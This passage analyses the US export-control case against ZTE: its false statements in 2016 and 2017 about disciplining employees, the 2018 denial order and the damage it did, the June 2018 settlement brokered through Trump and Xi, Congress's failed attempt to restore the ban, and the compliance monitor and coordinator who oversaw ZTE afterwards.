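During the settlement talks, ZTE had tried to show that it was punishing the people responsible for the Iranian trade. On 30 November 2016 its outside lawyers wrote to the US government about disciplinary measures that ZTE said it had taken on its own initiative, and others it would take soon. These included letters of reprimand and, for some employees, a 30% to 50% cut in their 2016 bonuses. ZTE called the measures necessary for "sending a strong message to ZTE employees" about compliance.

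On 20 July 2017, four months into its probation, ZTE sent a follow-up letter confirming that it had carried out the measures against nine named employees. US agents had wanted to interview nearly all of them during the investigation. Some had signed the 2011 memorandum or appeared in it as core members of the scheme, and others had met the chief executive to discuss how to keep evading US law. Three had belonged to the Contract Data Induction Team, which had removed evidence of the Iranian trade from ZTE's databases. ZTE described its disciplinary action as "significant and sufficient to prevent past misconduct from occurring again at ZTE".

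In the two letters, ZTE said it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials. On 2 February 2018 BIS asked for a status report on all of them, including their current jobs, their responsibilities, and their pay and bonuses since 7 March 2017. To answer, ZTE would have had to produce personnel records showing what discipline it had imposed.

On 6 March, ZTE's lawyers told BIS in a conference call that both letters contained false statements. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out what was false:

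- ZTE had not sent the letters of reprimand described in November 2016. It sent them only in March 2018, about a month after BIS asked for the status report.
- ZTE had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned, and had paid in full the bonuses it had promised to cut.

Some of the 39 had left ZTE as early as 2012 or 2013, long before the first letter, so it would be wrong to conclude that 38 of them received bonuses they should have lost. ZTE had said that these people left by "mutual understanding". BIS suspected that ZTE had included them to make its list of disciplined staff longer, but did not count their entries among the false statements, nor those of the four executives who had to leave under the plea agreement. BIS did not publish how many people should have received a reprimand or a smaller bonus.

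The July 2017 letter clearly breached ZTE's probation, because ZTE sent it after the probation began. The November 2016 letter was less straightforward, because ZTE sent it four months before the probation began. BIS relied on an EAR rule that treats a statement to the government as continuing in effect and requires whoever made it to correct it in writing as soon as they learn that a material fact or intention has changed. On that reading, ZTE was in breach from the first day of its probation until 8 March 2018, when it began to correct the record in writing.

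### ZTE's defence

BIS notified ZTE on 13 March 2018 that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties. ZTE replied three days later and confirmed that the statements were false. It said it had now sent the reprimands, would deduct the missed cuts from current employees' 2017 bonuses as far as Chinese law allowed, and would try to recover money from certain former employees.

ZTE mainly argued that it could not have meant to deceive anyone, because doing so would have been irrational. It asked why it would risk another $300 million and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and reducing some bonuses. It was still investigating what had happened and asked BIS not to act until it could answer that question.

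This argument about motive has some force. ZTE had just paid $892 million, and the savings on a few dozen bonuses would have been trivial by comparison. An administrative failure, or middle managers protecting their colleagues, would explain the facts at least as well as the board deciding to risk the company. But neither explanation accounts for the July letter. By then the 2016 bonuses were due, and someone at ZTE could have checked the payroll before the company assured the government that it had disciplined nine named people.

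### BIS's answer

Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary of Commerce for export enforcement, approved ZTE's settlement in March 2017 and signed the order activating the ban on 15 April 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave three main answers to ZTE's defence.

Majauskas called ZTE's reasons for the false statements "red herrings", because the terms of probation required ZTE to tell the truth and ZTE admitted that it had not. ZTE asked for more time to investigate, but an investigation could not make the letters true, and Majauskas thought ZTE mainly wanted to postpone the consequences.

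He also rejected the argument that ZTE was too sensible to risk lying. The company had already made decisions that looked irrational when it kept shipping to Iran after learning that it was under investigation, then lied to investigators and destroyed evidence.

BIS could have demanded the suspended $300 million, but Majauskas reasoned that this was unlikely to make ZTE honest when $892 million had not. He concluded that ZTE was "incapable of being, or unwilling to be, a reliable and trustworthy recipient" of American goods, software and technology. BIS therefore activated the denial order for the full seven years instead of demanding the $300 million.

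BIS had a much stronger case than ZTE on whether ZTE had broken its probation, since ZTE had admitted the central facts. The choice of penalty is more open to argument. The 2017 settlement allowed BIS to impose a denial order of up to seven years, or to modify the suspension instead of revoking it. Majauskas explained why a fine alone would not be enough, but not why a ban of one or two years would have failed. He also wrote that ZTE had sent a message to its staff "from the top" by paying the bonuses in full, but did not identify who had approved the payments or who knew in July 2017 that the letter was false.

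### The public argument

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), Ross said that ZTE had lied when the government first caught it, during the reprieve that followed, and again on probation. "Instead of reprimanding ZTE staff and senior management, ZTE rewarded them," he said.

ZTE (2018) replied on 20 April that the penalty was "unacceptable" and unfair. It said it had itself found the problem and reported it immediately, had taken measures against those who might be responsible, and had hired an American law firm to investigate independently. It also said it had spent more than $50 million on compliance in 2017, trained over 65,000 employees and given the court-appointed monitor more than 132,000 pages of documents. It was prepared to go to court if talks failed. ZTE's chairman, Yin Yimin, held a news conference that afternoon,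 according to Caixin Global's *ZTE Calls U.S. Sanctions ‘Unacceptable,’ Complains of Unfair Treatment* (2018).

The two sides' accounts of who discovered the false statements can be reconciled. ZTE told BIS about the statements before BIS had found them, but 32 days after BIS had asked for the pay records that would have exposed them, which makes this a weak form of self-reporting. The compliance spending is better evidence for ZTE, because it suggests that the company was changing some of its practices. But BIS's complaint was that ZTE had lied about how it treated the people responsible for the violations, and training other employees did not address that.

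BIS imposed the ban during President Trump's trade dispute with China, and some people suspected a connection. The Commerce Department described the order as a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions". The documents partly support this, because BIS was following up specific promises in an agreement ZTE had signed a year earlier, and ZTE admitted breaking them. They do not rule out that the trade dispute affected how severe a penalty BIS chose.

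### What the order forbade

The order took effect on the day Majauskas signed it and was to last until 13 March 2025. It cut ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun off from American supplies and repairs, and barred them from using, storing, selling or transporting American exports covered by the EAR. The same ban applied to their directors, employees and agents when acting for them. Outsiders could not lend the two companies money to acquire such items, or use such items to service the companies' other equipment, even equipment with no American parts. BIS could extend the order to related companies after giving them notice and a chance to comment.

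Under the 2017 settlement, the seven-year ban would start when BIS determined that ZTE had broken its probation. BIS instead counted from the notice it had sent ZTE on 13 March 2018, so the ban would have lasted about a month less than seven years.

ZTE was now under the ban its lawyers had warned of in 2011, though the conduct that triggered it was much pettier than the sales that had worried them.

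### The damage to ZTE

Trading in ZTE's shares stopped on 17 April, two days after the order, and the company extended the halt on 25 April (ZTE's *Announcement Regarding Continued Suspension of Trading*). Trading resumed on 13 June, after ZTE reached a new settlement with Washington, and the Hong Kong shares fell 41.6% that day (Caixin Global's *ZTE Shares Plunge as Trading Resumes After Costly U.S. Settlement* (2018)). The fall reflected two months of bad news and investors' worries about the cost of the new settlement, so it does not isolate the ban's effect.

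On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operating activities had stopped (ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement*). Customers could no longer buy from its website or from its shop on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping platform, according to CGTN's *ZTE business operations 'have ceased' after US denial order*. Morris (2018), in *ZTE Ceases Business Operations After US Ban*, wrote that the company's survival appeared to be at stake. This was close to what ZTE had predicted in March, when its claim that a ban would destroy it had sounded like a negotiating line.

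The stoppage lasted until mid-July, when BIS lifted the order (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018)). The company's accounts for the first half of the year, in ZTE's *2018 Interim Report Summary and Results Announcement* (2018), therefore cover about 11 of the 13 weeks of the ban:

| Billions of renminbi | First half of 2017 | First half of 2018 |
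|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 54.0 | 39.4 |
| – from network operators | 32.4 | 23.5 |
| – from phones and other consumer products | 17.9 | 11.5 |
| – from governments and companies | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Operating profit or loss | 3.3 | −1.8 |
| Net profit or loss | 2.3 | −7.8 |

Reuters' *China's ZTE posts 1.1 billion first-half loss* (2018) converted the net loss of 7.8 billion renminbi to $1.1 billion. Most of the loss came from the $1 billion penalty ZTE paid to have the ban lifted, so the total overstates the business ZTE lost because of the ban. Excluding that penalty and other exceptional items, ZTE lost about 2.4 billion renminbi, compared with a profit of nearly 2 billion a year earlier.

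Telecompaper's *ZTE posts H1 loss of CNY 7.8 bln as revenues fall 27%* (2018) gave a loss of 5.4 billion renminbi for the first quarter, which ended two weeks before the ban began. ZTE had presumably charged the later penalty to that quarter, since the ban could not yet have stopped sales. If so, the second-quarter loss of about 2.4 billion renminbi is a reasonable estimate of what the stoppage cost ZTE up to the end of June.

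ZTE's revenue fell by 37% outside China, compared with 20% at home. It nearly halved in the rest of Asia and fell by about a third in Europe, the Americas and Oceania. ZTE's gross margin in those three regions went from about 20% to zero, so sales there barely covered their direct costs. Only sales to governments and companies grew. Spending on research and development fell by 24% while ZTE was competing to supply the first 5G networks.

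### Suppliers and network operators

ZTE had a month's notice that the ban might come, but its American suppliers had none. Orrick noted that BIS issued the order on a Sunday and gave companies no time to wind down business with ZTE. Suppliers had to work out what they were required to do to stop goods already in transit. The order also complicated collecting payment for goods delivered before 15 April, because it restricted dealings connected with those goods.

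Neither BIS's order nor ZTE's public reply included an estimate of what the ban would cost American companies. Based on the *South China Morning Post*'s 2017 figure of $2.6 billion a year for ZTE's American purchases, a three-month ban would have interrupted roughly $650 million of sales. Suppliers' losses may have been smaller, because they may have recovered some of these sales after the ban ended or sold the goods to someone else.

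BIS did not discuss the effect on suppliers when it explained its decision. Orrick took the order as a sign that the US government was willing to let American companies suffer severe collateral damage to punish a foreign one.

The order also made it harder for phone companies to maintain their ZTE equipment. Operators usually depend on the manufacturer for spare parts, repairs and software updates, and ZTE could no longer provide any that involved American exports subject to the EAR. If an operator returned a faulty unit to ZTE, nobody could lawfully repair it with American parts covered by the order while ZTE had it. An operator could also break the order itself by buying new equipment from ZTE that included such parts. BIS made no exception for existing networks, but the order did not require operators to switch them off, and other firms could still service equipment that the operators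 owned.

ZTE's revenue from network operators fell by 8.8 billion renminbi, or 27%, in the first half of 2018. Operators therefore received much less from ZTE than a year earlier, but the figure doesn't show whether they cancelled orders or ZTE failed to deliver, or how well their existing networks ran. According to Orrick, the disruption put BIS under pressure within weeks of the ban to suspend or limit the order in return for new commitments from ZTE.

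## The June 2018 deal that restored ZTE's access

BIS intended its ban on ZTE to last until March 2025, but lifted it on 13 July 2018, after 89 days. During the ban, China's president, Xi Jinping, asked President Trump to help the company, and Trump told the Commerce Department to find a way to do so. BIS then replaced the ban with a new settlement.

### Xi's request and Trump's announcement

At the time of the ban, the White House was threatening tariffs on up to $150 billion of Chinese goods. On 3 and 4 May, a US delegation that included Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross held talks with Vice Premier Liu He in Beijing. Chinese officials objected to ZTE's punishment, and the Americans agreed to relay the objection to Trump, according to Plant, a Canadian manufacturing magazine.

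Xi then raised the matter himself in a phone call with Trump on the evening of 8 May, according to John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time. Zheng summarised Bolton's account in *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’*. Bolton wrote that Trump called the restrictions on ZTE "very strong, even harsh" and said he had told Ross to work something out for China. Xi said he would owe Trump a favour if that happened, and Trump replied that he was doing it because of Xi.

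Bolton had fallen out with Trump by the time he published this, but Trump's own remarks support the main point. According to a White House transcript, Trump told reporters on 17 May that Xi had asked him to look at ZTE because the ban was "very harmful to them in terms of their jobs".

Trump made the reversal public in his *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, four days after ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. He wrote that he and Xi were working together to get ZTE back into business, that China had lost too many jobs, and that the Commerce Department "has been instructed to get it done!" A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by WBUR (2018) said that the tweet surprised many of his closest advisers and that government departments had not discussed the policy together beforehand. That is compatible with Bolton's account if Trump had spoken only to Ross.

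Trump gave more reasons over the next ten days. On 14 May he said that ZTE bought a large share of its parts from American companies. On 22 May he said that those companies had complained to the administration, and that he was looking at the case "as a favor" to Xi, according to the White House record. He also wanted China's help with North Korea, and was due to meet its leader, Kim Jong-un, in Singapore on 12 June. He said that whenever he talked to China about trade, he was also thinking about China's border with North Korea. ZTE had admitted illegally supplying North Korea, which made this an awkward reason to help the company.

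### Was the deal separate from the trade talks?

On 14 May, Ross told reporters that he was looking for "alternative remedies" to the ban, but that the ZTE case was "an enforcement action separate from trade". Within hours, Trump tweeted that ZTE's purchases from American suppliers were "reflective of the larger trade deal" he was negotiating with China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by AJOT, an American shipping journal.

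The White House's formal position was closer to Ross's. RCR Wireless News' *Trump working with Chinese authorities to save ZTE* quoted a statement that Ross would use his independent judgment to resolve the case on its facts. But Trump claimed in his *Tweets of May 16, 2018* that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal". According to Caixin Global's *U.S. Could Seek ‘Harsh’ Changes to ZTE, White House Adviser Says* (2018), the president's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said two days later that Ross would make a recommendation to Trump. The enforcement decision that BIS had made in April was therefore now going to the president.

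Ross announced the settlement on 7 June and again denied that it was connected with trade. *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal* (Gillison, 2018) noted that Beijing had reportedly offered to increase its purchases only days earlier. That weekend Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, said on television that Trump had done the deal "as a personal favor to the president of China", to show goodwill for "bigger efforts". FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal* contrasted this with Ross's statement on CNBC that enforcement was "quite separate and apart" from the negotiations.

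Ross's account is hard to believe as an explanation for the deal, since the president and his trade adviser both contradicted it. It is more credible as a description of the terms. On 22 May Trump had said he envisaged a fine of perhaps $1.3 billion, new managers and directors, strict security rules, and a requirement for ZTE to buy a large share of its parts from American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's agreement with ZTE includes versions of the first three, but it does not mention tariffs or require ZTE to buy anything.

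After imposing the ban, BIS allowed ZTE to make a further submission about the false letters on staff discipline. ZTE could have used this to contest the findings, but it admitted every violation described in the April order. BIS then changed the penalty without conceding that the ban had been a mistake.

### How much ZTE paid

Officials and journalists used several totals for the penalty, depending on whether they included the escrow and the 2017 payments:

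| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | The new fine, which ZTE paid in June 2018 |
| $1.4 billion | The new fine and the $400 million in escrow |
| $1.761 billion | BIS's whole civil penalty: the $1.4 billion and the $361 million ZTE paid BIS in 2017 |
| $2.29 billion | The $1.4 billion and the $892 million ZTE paid all three agencies in 2017 |

The last figure, from Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018), is larger than BIS's penalty because it includes about $531 million that ZTE paid under settlements with the Justice Department and OFAC. Ross rounded the 2017 payments up to $1 billion in the interview reported by Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018), which would make the total $2.4 billion.

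ZTE paid about $1.89 billion. It keeps the $400 million in escrow if it completes its ten-year probation without a breach.

The $400 million escrow replaced the $300 million penalty that BIS had suspended in 2017, and it made the money easier for BIS to collect. BIS would have had to collect the $300 million from ZTE, whereas the $400 million had to be in a bank headquartered in the United States. If BIS finds a breach, the escrow agent must release whatever amount BIS demands as soon as it receives the order.

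### New boards and managers

The 2017 plea agreement had forced out only four executives. *Letting ZTE Off the Hook, Again?*, published in May 2018 by the Wisconsin Project, the research group behind Iran Watch, found that 13 of ZTE's 14 directors had served on the board during the Iranian scheme. The chief executive, Zhao Xianming, had taken over only in April 2016, but he had worked at ZTE since 2001 and had been an executive vice president.

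The new settlement gave ZTE 30 days to replace the entire boards of ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun. ZTE also had to dismiss everyone at the two companies ranked senior vice president or above, along with any executive or officer responsible for the conduct behind the 2017 charges or the 2018 ban. No part of the group could rehire them, although BIS could grant exemptions.

The deal forced senior managers out even if nobody had shown that they did anything wrong. But compliance was easier to verify than under the earlier arrangement, when BIS relied on ZTE's word about reprimands and bonuses inside the company, because a listed company can't easily pretend to have replaced its board.

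Each new board had to set up an audit or compliance committee with at least three independent directors. The board's chair could sit on the committee but not lead it. ZTE had 90 days to tell BIS in detail how far the Chinese government owned or controlled it. But the deal did not require ZTE to change its owners, so the shareholders who had chosen the old directors could also choose the new ones.

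ZTE also had to publish, in Chinese and English, the export classification of every item it handled that was subject to the EAR, with calculations of the controlled American content where relevant. This was a considerable change for a company that had hidden American goods among foreign ones in its shipments to Iran. Customers could more easily see which products needed a US licence, so it was harder for them to claim they did not know.

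### What could bring the ban back

Breaches other than illegal exports could also activate the new ten-year denial order. The settlement kept the main conditions from 2017, including those on audits, export records and the reporting of violations. ZTE would also be in breach if it failed to fund the escrow on time or obstructed the compliance team that BIS chose to oversee it.

As in 2017, BIS could respond by taking the suspended money, activating the ban or revoking export licences. It could revoke any licence in which ZTE has an interest, including the later one for H200 chips. ZTE gave up its right to an administrative appeal against a decision to activate the ban. It also cannot shed its obligations by reorganising. If, during its probation, ZTE sells a business that handles items subject to the EAR, the contract must bind the buyer to the settlement.

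The agreement says that BIS "may" activate the suspended ban after a breach, and BIS can also modify the suspension instead of ending it. Navarro made the terms sound more automatic when he described them as "three strikes you're out" and said that ZTE would be "shut down" if it did one more thing wrong. Ross was more accurate when he said, "We still retain the power to shut them down again." BIS would have to decide whether to use that power after a minor breach, and in 2018 the president had shown that he was willing to intervene in such decisions.

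### BIS lifts the ban

When BIS published the settlement on 11 June, it warned companies that the ban on supplying ZTE would remain in force until ZTE had paid the fine and funded the escrow account. According to Akin Gump, BIS added that lifting the ban would not excuse violations committed before then. Suppliers could apply for individual waivers, and BIS was still reviewing applications.

ZTE therefore had a strong reason to pay early. It had 60 days to pay the $1 billion and 90 days to put the $400 million in escrow, but did both within 35 days. On 13 July Richard Majauskas, the official who had activated the ban, signed an order ending it and directing ZTE's removal from BIS's list of denied persons. The order took effect immediately and left the rest of the settlement unchanged.

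In its termination order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the two payments as its reason for lifting the ban. It did not address Majauskas's argument in April that a fine alone would not make ZTE honest. The settlement's other terms address that argument better than the payments do, because they put new people in charge of ZTE and gave BIS its own overseers inside the company. ZTE had replaced both boards and its senior leadership by the day the ban ended, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018).

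### The Senate tries to restore the ban

Opposition in Congress began before the terms were public. In May the Senate Banking Committee voted 23 to 2 for an amendment by Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, that would stop the president from easing penalties on Chinese telecoms companies that had broken export or sanctions law. A news report reposted in WTO Center's *Trump* called the vote a rebuke to the president.

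On 7 June, the day Ross announced the settlement, Senators Chris Van Hollen and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed a stronger version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Van Hollen's office published the text in *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*. If BIS lifted the ban before the bill became law, the ban would return on the day of enactment. Before easing it, the administration would then have to wait 30 days after the president certified that ZTE had gone a year without breaking US law and was cooperating fully with any investigations.

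Those conditions would have been very hard for ZTE to survive. It began to correct its false statements in writing only on 8 March 2018, so the clean year could not have ended before March 2019, nor the ban before April. The first ban had stopped ZTE's main operations within weeks. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican and one of the amendment's sponsors, later said that he had fought "to put ZTE out of business".

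Detrick (2018) reported in *Senate Moves to Block Trump's Settlement With China's ZTE* that the Senate had adopted the measure by 12 June. Six days later it passed the defence bill by 85 to 10, which Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE* also presented as a rebuke to Trump. That overstates what the vote shows about ZTE, because the same bill authorised $716 billion of military spending (Washington Examiner, *Senate passes defense bill with measure that would kill Trump's ZTE deal*, 2018). The committee's 23 to 2 vote is better evidence that both parties objected to the president's plan.

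The House of Representatives had passed a much milder provision. It would have barred the Defense Department from dealing with entities that used certain telecoms equipment (Lincoln Daily News, *Senate passes defense bill, battle looms with Trump over China's ZTE*). ZTE would still have been free to buy American parts. House and Senate negotiators had to choose between the two approaches.

### Why Congress gave way

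On 13 July, as BIS was lifting the ban, six senators wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees asking them to keep the Senate's version (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Urge NDAA Conferees to Include ZTE Ban*, 2018). The negotiators dropped that version less than a week later.

One reason was pressure from the White House, which lobbied heavily against the provision, according to several congressional sources in Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018). The article also described a budget problem. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had concluded that restoring the ban would lose the government $1.3 billion from ZTE's fine, and Congress would have had to find that money elsewhere. One congressional source said there were ways to find it, and thought Democrats were "happy to use CBO as cover"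 because they had not fought very hard. The estimate is puzzling because ZTE had already paid $1 billion by then.

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had just agreed with Republican lawmakers to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for security risks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018), Rubio said that Congress "had to cave on #ZTE in order to get it". Senator Tom Cotton's office said the senators' letter of 13 July had asked for both the stronger committee and the ZTE measure.

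These explanations are compatible, and the White House's role was probably the most important factor. Mnuchin negotiated the investment deal for the administration, and the *Wall Street Journal* had identified him in May as the key figure in the discussions about ZTE. Rubio voted against the final defence bill, the first time he had opposed one in seven years as a senator. Van Hollen voted for it but blamed Republican negotiators for giving in to the White House and to ZTE's lobbying, according to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*.

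### Section 889

Congress instead passed Section 889 of the defence act for the 2019 financial year, which restricts federal agencies from buying equipment and services from ZTE and Huawei, and from contracting with companies that use them. The Benton Institute's *Republican Senators drop bid to block President Trump from helping Chinese telecom* pointed out that ZTE could still do business with private American companies.

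Section 889 and the Senate's abandoned ban on selling American parts to ZTE address different risks. Several of the deal's opponents worried that China could use ZTE's equipment to spy on Americans. Section 889, a procurement ban, deals with part of that risk by keeping the equipment out of government networks, whereas the Senate's ban would have reduced it mainly by ruining the company. But Section 889 does not restrict what ZTE itself may buy, so it did not stop American suppliers from selling ZTE components in 2018 or prevent a licence for Nvidia chips in 2026.

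### The arguments for and against the deal

Ross defended the settlement as a stronger deterrent than the one it replaced. He argued that other companies would take notice when the United States removed ZTE's whole management, fined it again and kept the ability to put it out of business. Unlike the ban, the settlement would also give BIS a compliance team of its own inside ZTE. Commerce valued the team's "unprecedented access" because it would let BIS detect violations much sooner.

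Trump's main argument about American interests was that the ban hurt ZTE's suppliers. Shen (2018), in *Saving ZTE Isn’t Just About Chinese Jobs*, agreed that American firms had a lot to lose. Plant cited figures from the research company IDC showing that ZTE bought more than 40% of its components from the United States. The *South China Morning Post*'s 2017 estimate was lower, but either figure means billions of dollars in sales. The harm to suppliers is a good argument against a seven-year ban, but a weaker one for reversing the ban at Xi's request, since BIS could have weighed that harm when it chose the penalty in April.

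Earl Lum, a telecoms analyst, told RCR Wireless News that the ban had brought the Chinese government to the negotiating table by threatening ZTE's survival, because the United States could do the same to Huawei.

Critics objected to bargaining over a legal penalty. On 15 May, 33 Senate Democrats wrote to Trump that bargaining over ZTE undermined the "historically sharp distinction" between enforcing export controls and making trade policy. Adam Segal, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said he was "flabbergasted" by Trump's willingness to bargain, according to Good Authority. The publication also noted that the United States does not usually trade away legal penalties for political or economic concessions.

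The Wisconsin Project was more concerned about the precedent. It warned that other companies and governments might seek similar treatment, and pointed out that US prosecutors were already investigating Huawei over Iran. It also noted that Trump offered to help ZTE just days after he withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and promised to punish companies that traded there.

Ross was right that the June settlement was much harsher than the 2017 one, and the critics did not show that a longer ban would have made ZTE more honest. But their objection to how the deal came about is persuasive. A suspended ban deters a company only if the company expects the government to enforce it, and in 2018 ZTE learned, as other Chinese companies could, that an appeal from China's president could end a ban within three months.

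The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, complained that the United States had "gotten nothing in return". If Trump had hoped for a trade agreement in return, he did not have one by 20 July. The talks had broken down, the United States had imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and Trump was threatening tariffs on all the rest.

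## Who has watched ZTE since, and what they found

From August 2018 to March 2022, two independent overseers monitored ZTE's export compliance. One was a monitor appointed by the court in the criminal case over Iran, who answered to the Justice Department and a federal judge in Dallas. The other was a special compliance coordinator, required by the June 2018 settlement, who answered to BIS. The monitor's term ended with ZTE's criminal probation in 2022, and the coordinator's is due to last until June 2028.

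### The court-appointed monitor

The monitor had to check that ZTE was keeping to its plea agreement and that its export compliance programme worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2017 agreement with ZTE let the monitor inspect documents, test computer systems and interview staff and directors, but the monitor was not supposed to reinvestigate the Iranian trade. The agreement called for an initial report and two follow-ups about a year apart. In each follow-up, the monitor had to certify whether ZTE had designed and carried out its export policies properly. ZTE's board, the Justice Department, BIS and OFAC received the reports.

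ZTE could try to withhold material by claiming legal privilege or state secrecy. If the monitor did not accept the claim, ZTE had to explain in writing what it was withholding, and the Justice Department could decide whether to ask for it. ZTE could also reject a recommendation as too costly or impractical. The Justice Department would hear both sides and could alert other parts of the government, but the agreement did not expressly let the department order ZTE to adopt the recommendation.

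If the monitor found credible evidence of an unreported violation, the usual first step was to tell ZTE's general counsel, who had to report it to the Justice Department. This relied on the general counsel's honesty, even though a previous general counsel had signed the 2011 memorandum on evading US law. But the monitor could go straight to the department if that seemed wiser, and had to report the matter there if ZTE had not done so within 14 business days.

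The plea agreement let ZTE propose three candidates for monitor, whom the Justice Department could accept or reject. Law360's *Texas Judge Adds 2 Years To ZTE Oversight In Sanctions Case* calls the monitor the judge's "hand-picked" choice, so Judge Ed Kinkeade seems to have played a larger part in the selection than the agreement provided for. Little is public about how ZTE and the monitor got on. The agreement referred disputes over the monitor's work plans to the Justice Department, so they could be settled without a court hearing.

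The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it received the monitor's first audit report in January 2018. On 2 February it asked ZTE for the personnel records that led the company to admit its false statements about discipline. The timing suggests that the report may have prompted the request, but outsiders can't confirm this because the report is confidential.

### The judge adds two years

Because of those false statements, Kinkeade also extended the monitor's term in the criminal case on 3 October 2018, from March 2020 to 22 March 2022. *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (Wu, 2018), citing a ZTE stock exchange filing, reported that he also gave the monitor powers to match those of the BIS coordinator.

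Kinkeade also extended ZTE's criminal probation from three years to five, according to BusinessWorld's *China’s ZTE exits probation after U.S. court ruling* (2022). Five years was the maximum, so he could not extend it again.

### The visa-fraud hearing

In March 2021 a federal grand jury in Georgia indicted Jianjun Yu, a former research director at ZTE's American subsidiary, and Gee-Kung Chang, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The case concerned J-1 visas, which let approved universities bring foreign researchers to the United States temporarily. Prosecutors alleged that from 2014 to 2018 the two men used the university's J-1 programme to bring in Chinese nationals who actually worked for ZTE in New Jersey. The paperwork said the researchers would work in Atlanta and not do research funded by private business, according to Law and Border's *ZTE Visa Fraud Allegations Found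 Credible by Texas Federal Judge*.

Prosecutors did not charge ZTE, and Chang pleaded not guilty. The case had nothing to do with exports, but it threatened ZTE's probation because ZTE had promised in its plea agreement that no part of the group would commit any federal felony during probation. The alleged scheme began before the plea and continued for at least several months after it.

Kinkeade held a hearing on 14 March 2022, eight days before the probation was due to end. ZTE argued that the events were more than three years old and that its new leaders had improved its export compliance. Its lawyer, Evans Rice, said that in 2020 the monitor had recognised "a sea change" in the company's commitment to compliance and cooperation.

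On 22 March, the last day of the probation, Kinkeade ruled that ZTE was legally responsible for what Yu had done, but he took no further action. ZTE had already served the longest possible probation and argued that it had also paid the maximum fine. The judge wrote that there was an "open question about legal tools left for the court". He encouraged the government to pursue any reasonable charges or penalties against ZTE, especially over exports.

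Torres Trade Law's *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close* called this the end of the largest criminal monitorship in US history and said ZTE had completed the terms of its probation. ZTE did serve the full time, but the judge had just held it responsible for a former director's misconduct, and he let the probation expire when he had few ways left to punish the company.

His assessment of ZTE's compliance was mixed, according to BusinessWorld. He said its export compliance programmes had been effectively "nonexistent" when he sentenced it in 2017, and that it had since "made strides", which he counted in its favour. But he summed up its compliance record as "sometimes". Rubio (2022) quoted that word six days later in a letter to the Commerce and Justice departments, as evidence that ZTE had not seriously committed to reform.

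The judge's view probably deserves more weight than the monitor's reported praise. Kinkeade had supervised the case for five years, while the "sea change" remark is public only because ZTE's lawyer repeated it in the company's defence. Both could be right, since a company can improve a great deal from almost nothing and still be unreliable.

### The special compliance coordinator

In August 2018, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced that BIS had chosen Roscoe C. Howard Jr. as coordinator. Howard was a partner at the law firm Barnes & Thornburg and had been the US attorney for the District of Columbia from 2001 to 2004. Under the June settlement, BIS should have made its choice by early July.

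The coordinator has more authority than the monitor had under the 2017 plea agreement:

| | Court-appointed monitor, 2017 terms | Special compliance coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Justice Department, from ZTE's candidates | BIS |
| Length of service | Three years | Ten years |
| Regular reports | Three in all | At least quarterly in the first year, then at least twice a year |
| Main recipients | ZTE's board, the Justice Department, BIS and OFAC | ZTE's chief executive and board, and BIS |
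| If ZTE objects | Justice Department considers both views | BIS decides, and its decision is final |

The agreement requires the coordinator to report "equally" to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, but in practice BIS has more power over the coordinator. BIS can remove the coordinator, while ZTE can only ask BIS to do so. BIS can also demand extra reports, which the coordinator may refuse to give ZTE's board. ZTE can't hire the coordinator or any of the coordinator's staff for five years after the arrangement ends, which makes them less likely to be lenient in the hope of a job there.

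ZTE must give the coordinator full access to staff, records, computer systems, facilities and technical information relevant to its compliance. It promised not to claim legal privilege over this material, though under the same clause nothing in the deal forces it to waive privilege. State secrecy may be a bigger gap, because ZTE kept the right to cite it when BIS asks for documents, and the clause on the coordinator's access does not mention it. But the agreement bars any limit on what the coordinator may share with BIS and other US agencies.

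BIS and ZTE expected the coordinator to need at least six assistants or professional staff, all paid by ZTE. *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) lists 62,568 employees across the ZTE group, so this is a small team. It can test samples of ZTE's work, but it must rely heavily on ZTE's own compliance staff to notice problems. ZTE's chief financial officer must certify regular accounts of the company's compliance spending, so the coordinator can see whether ZTE is cutting it.

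ZTE also agreed to nine audits. The monitor's three reports counted as the first three, and the coordinator is responsible for the other six, each covering 12 months. With every report, ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify under penalty of perjury that, to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry, the group is complying with the settlement. These certificates put the two officers at personal risk, unlike the earlier lawyers' letters on staff discipline.

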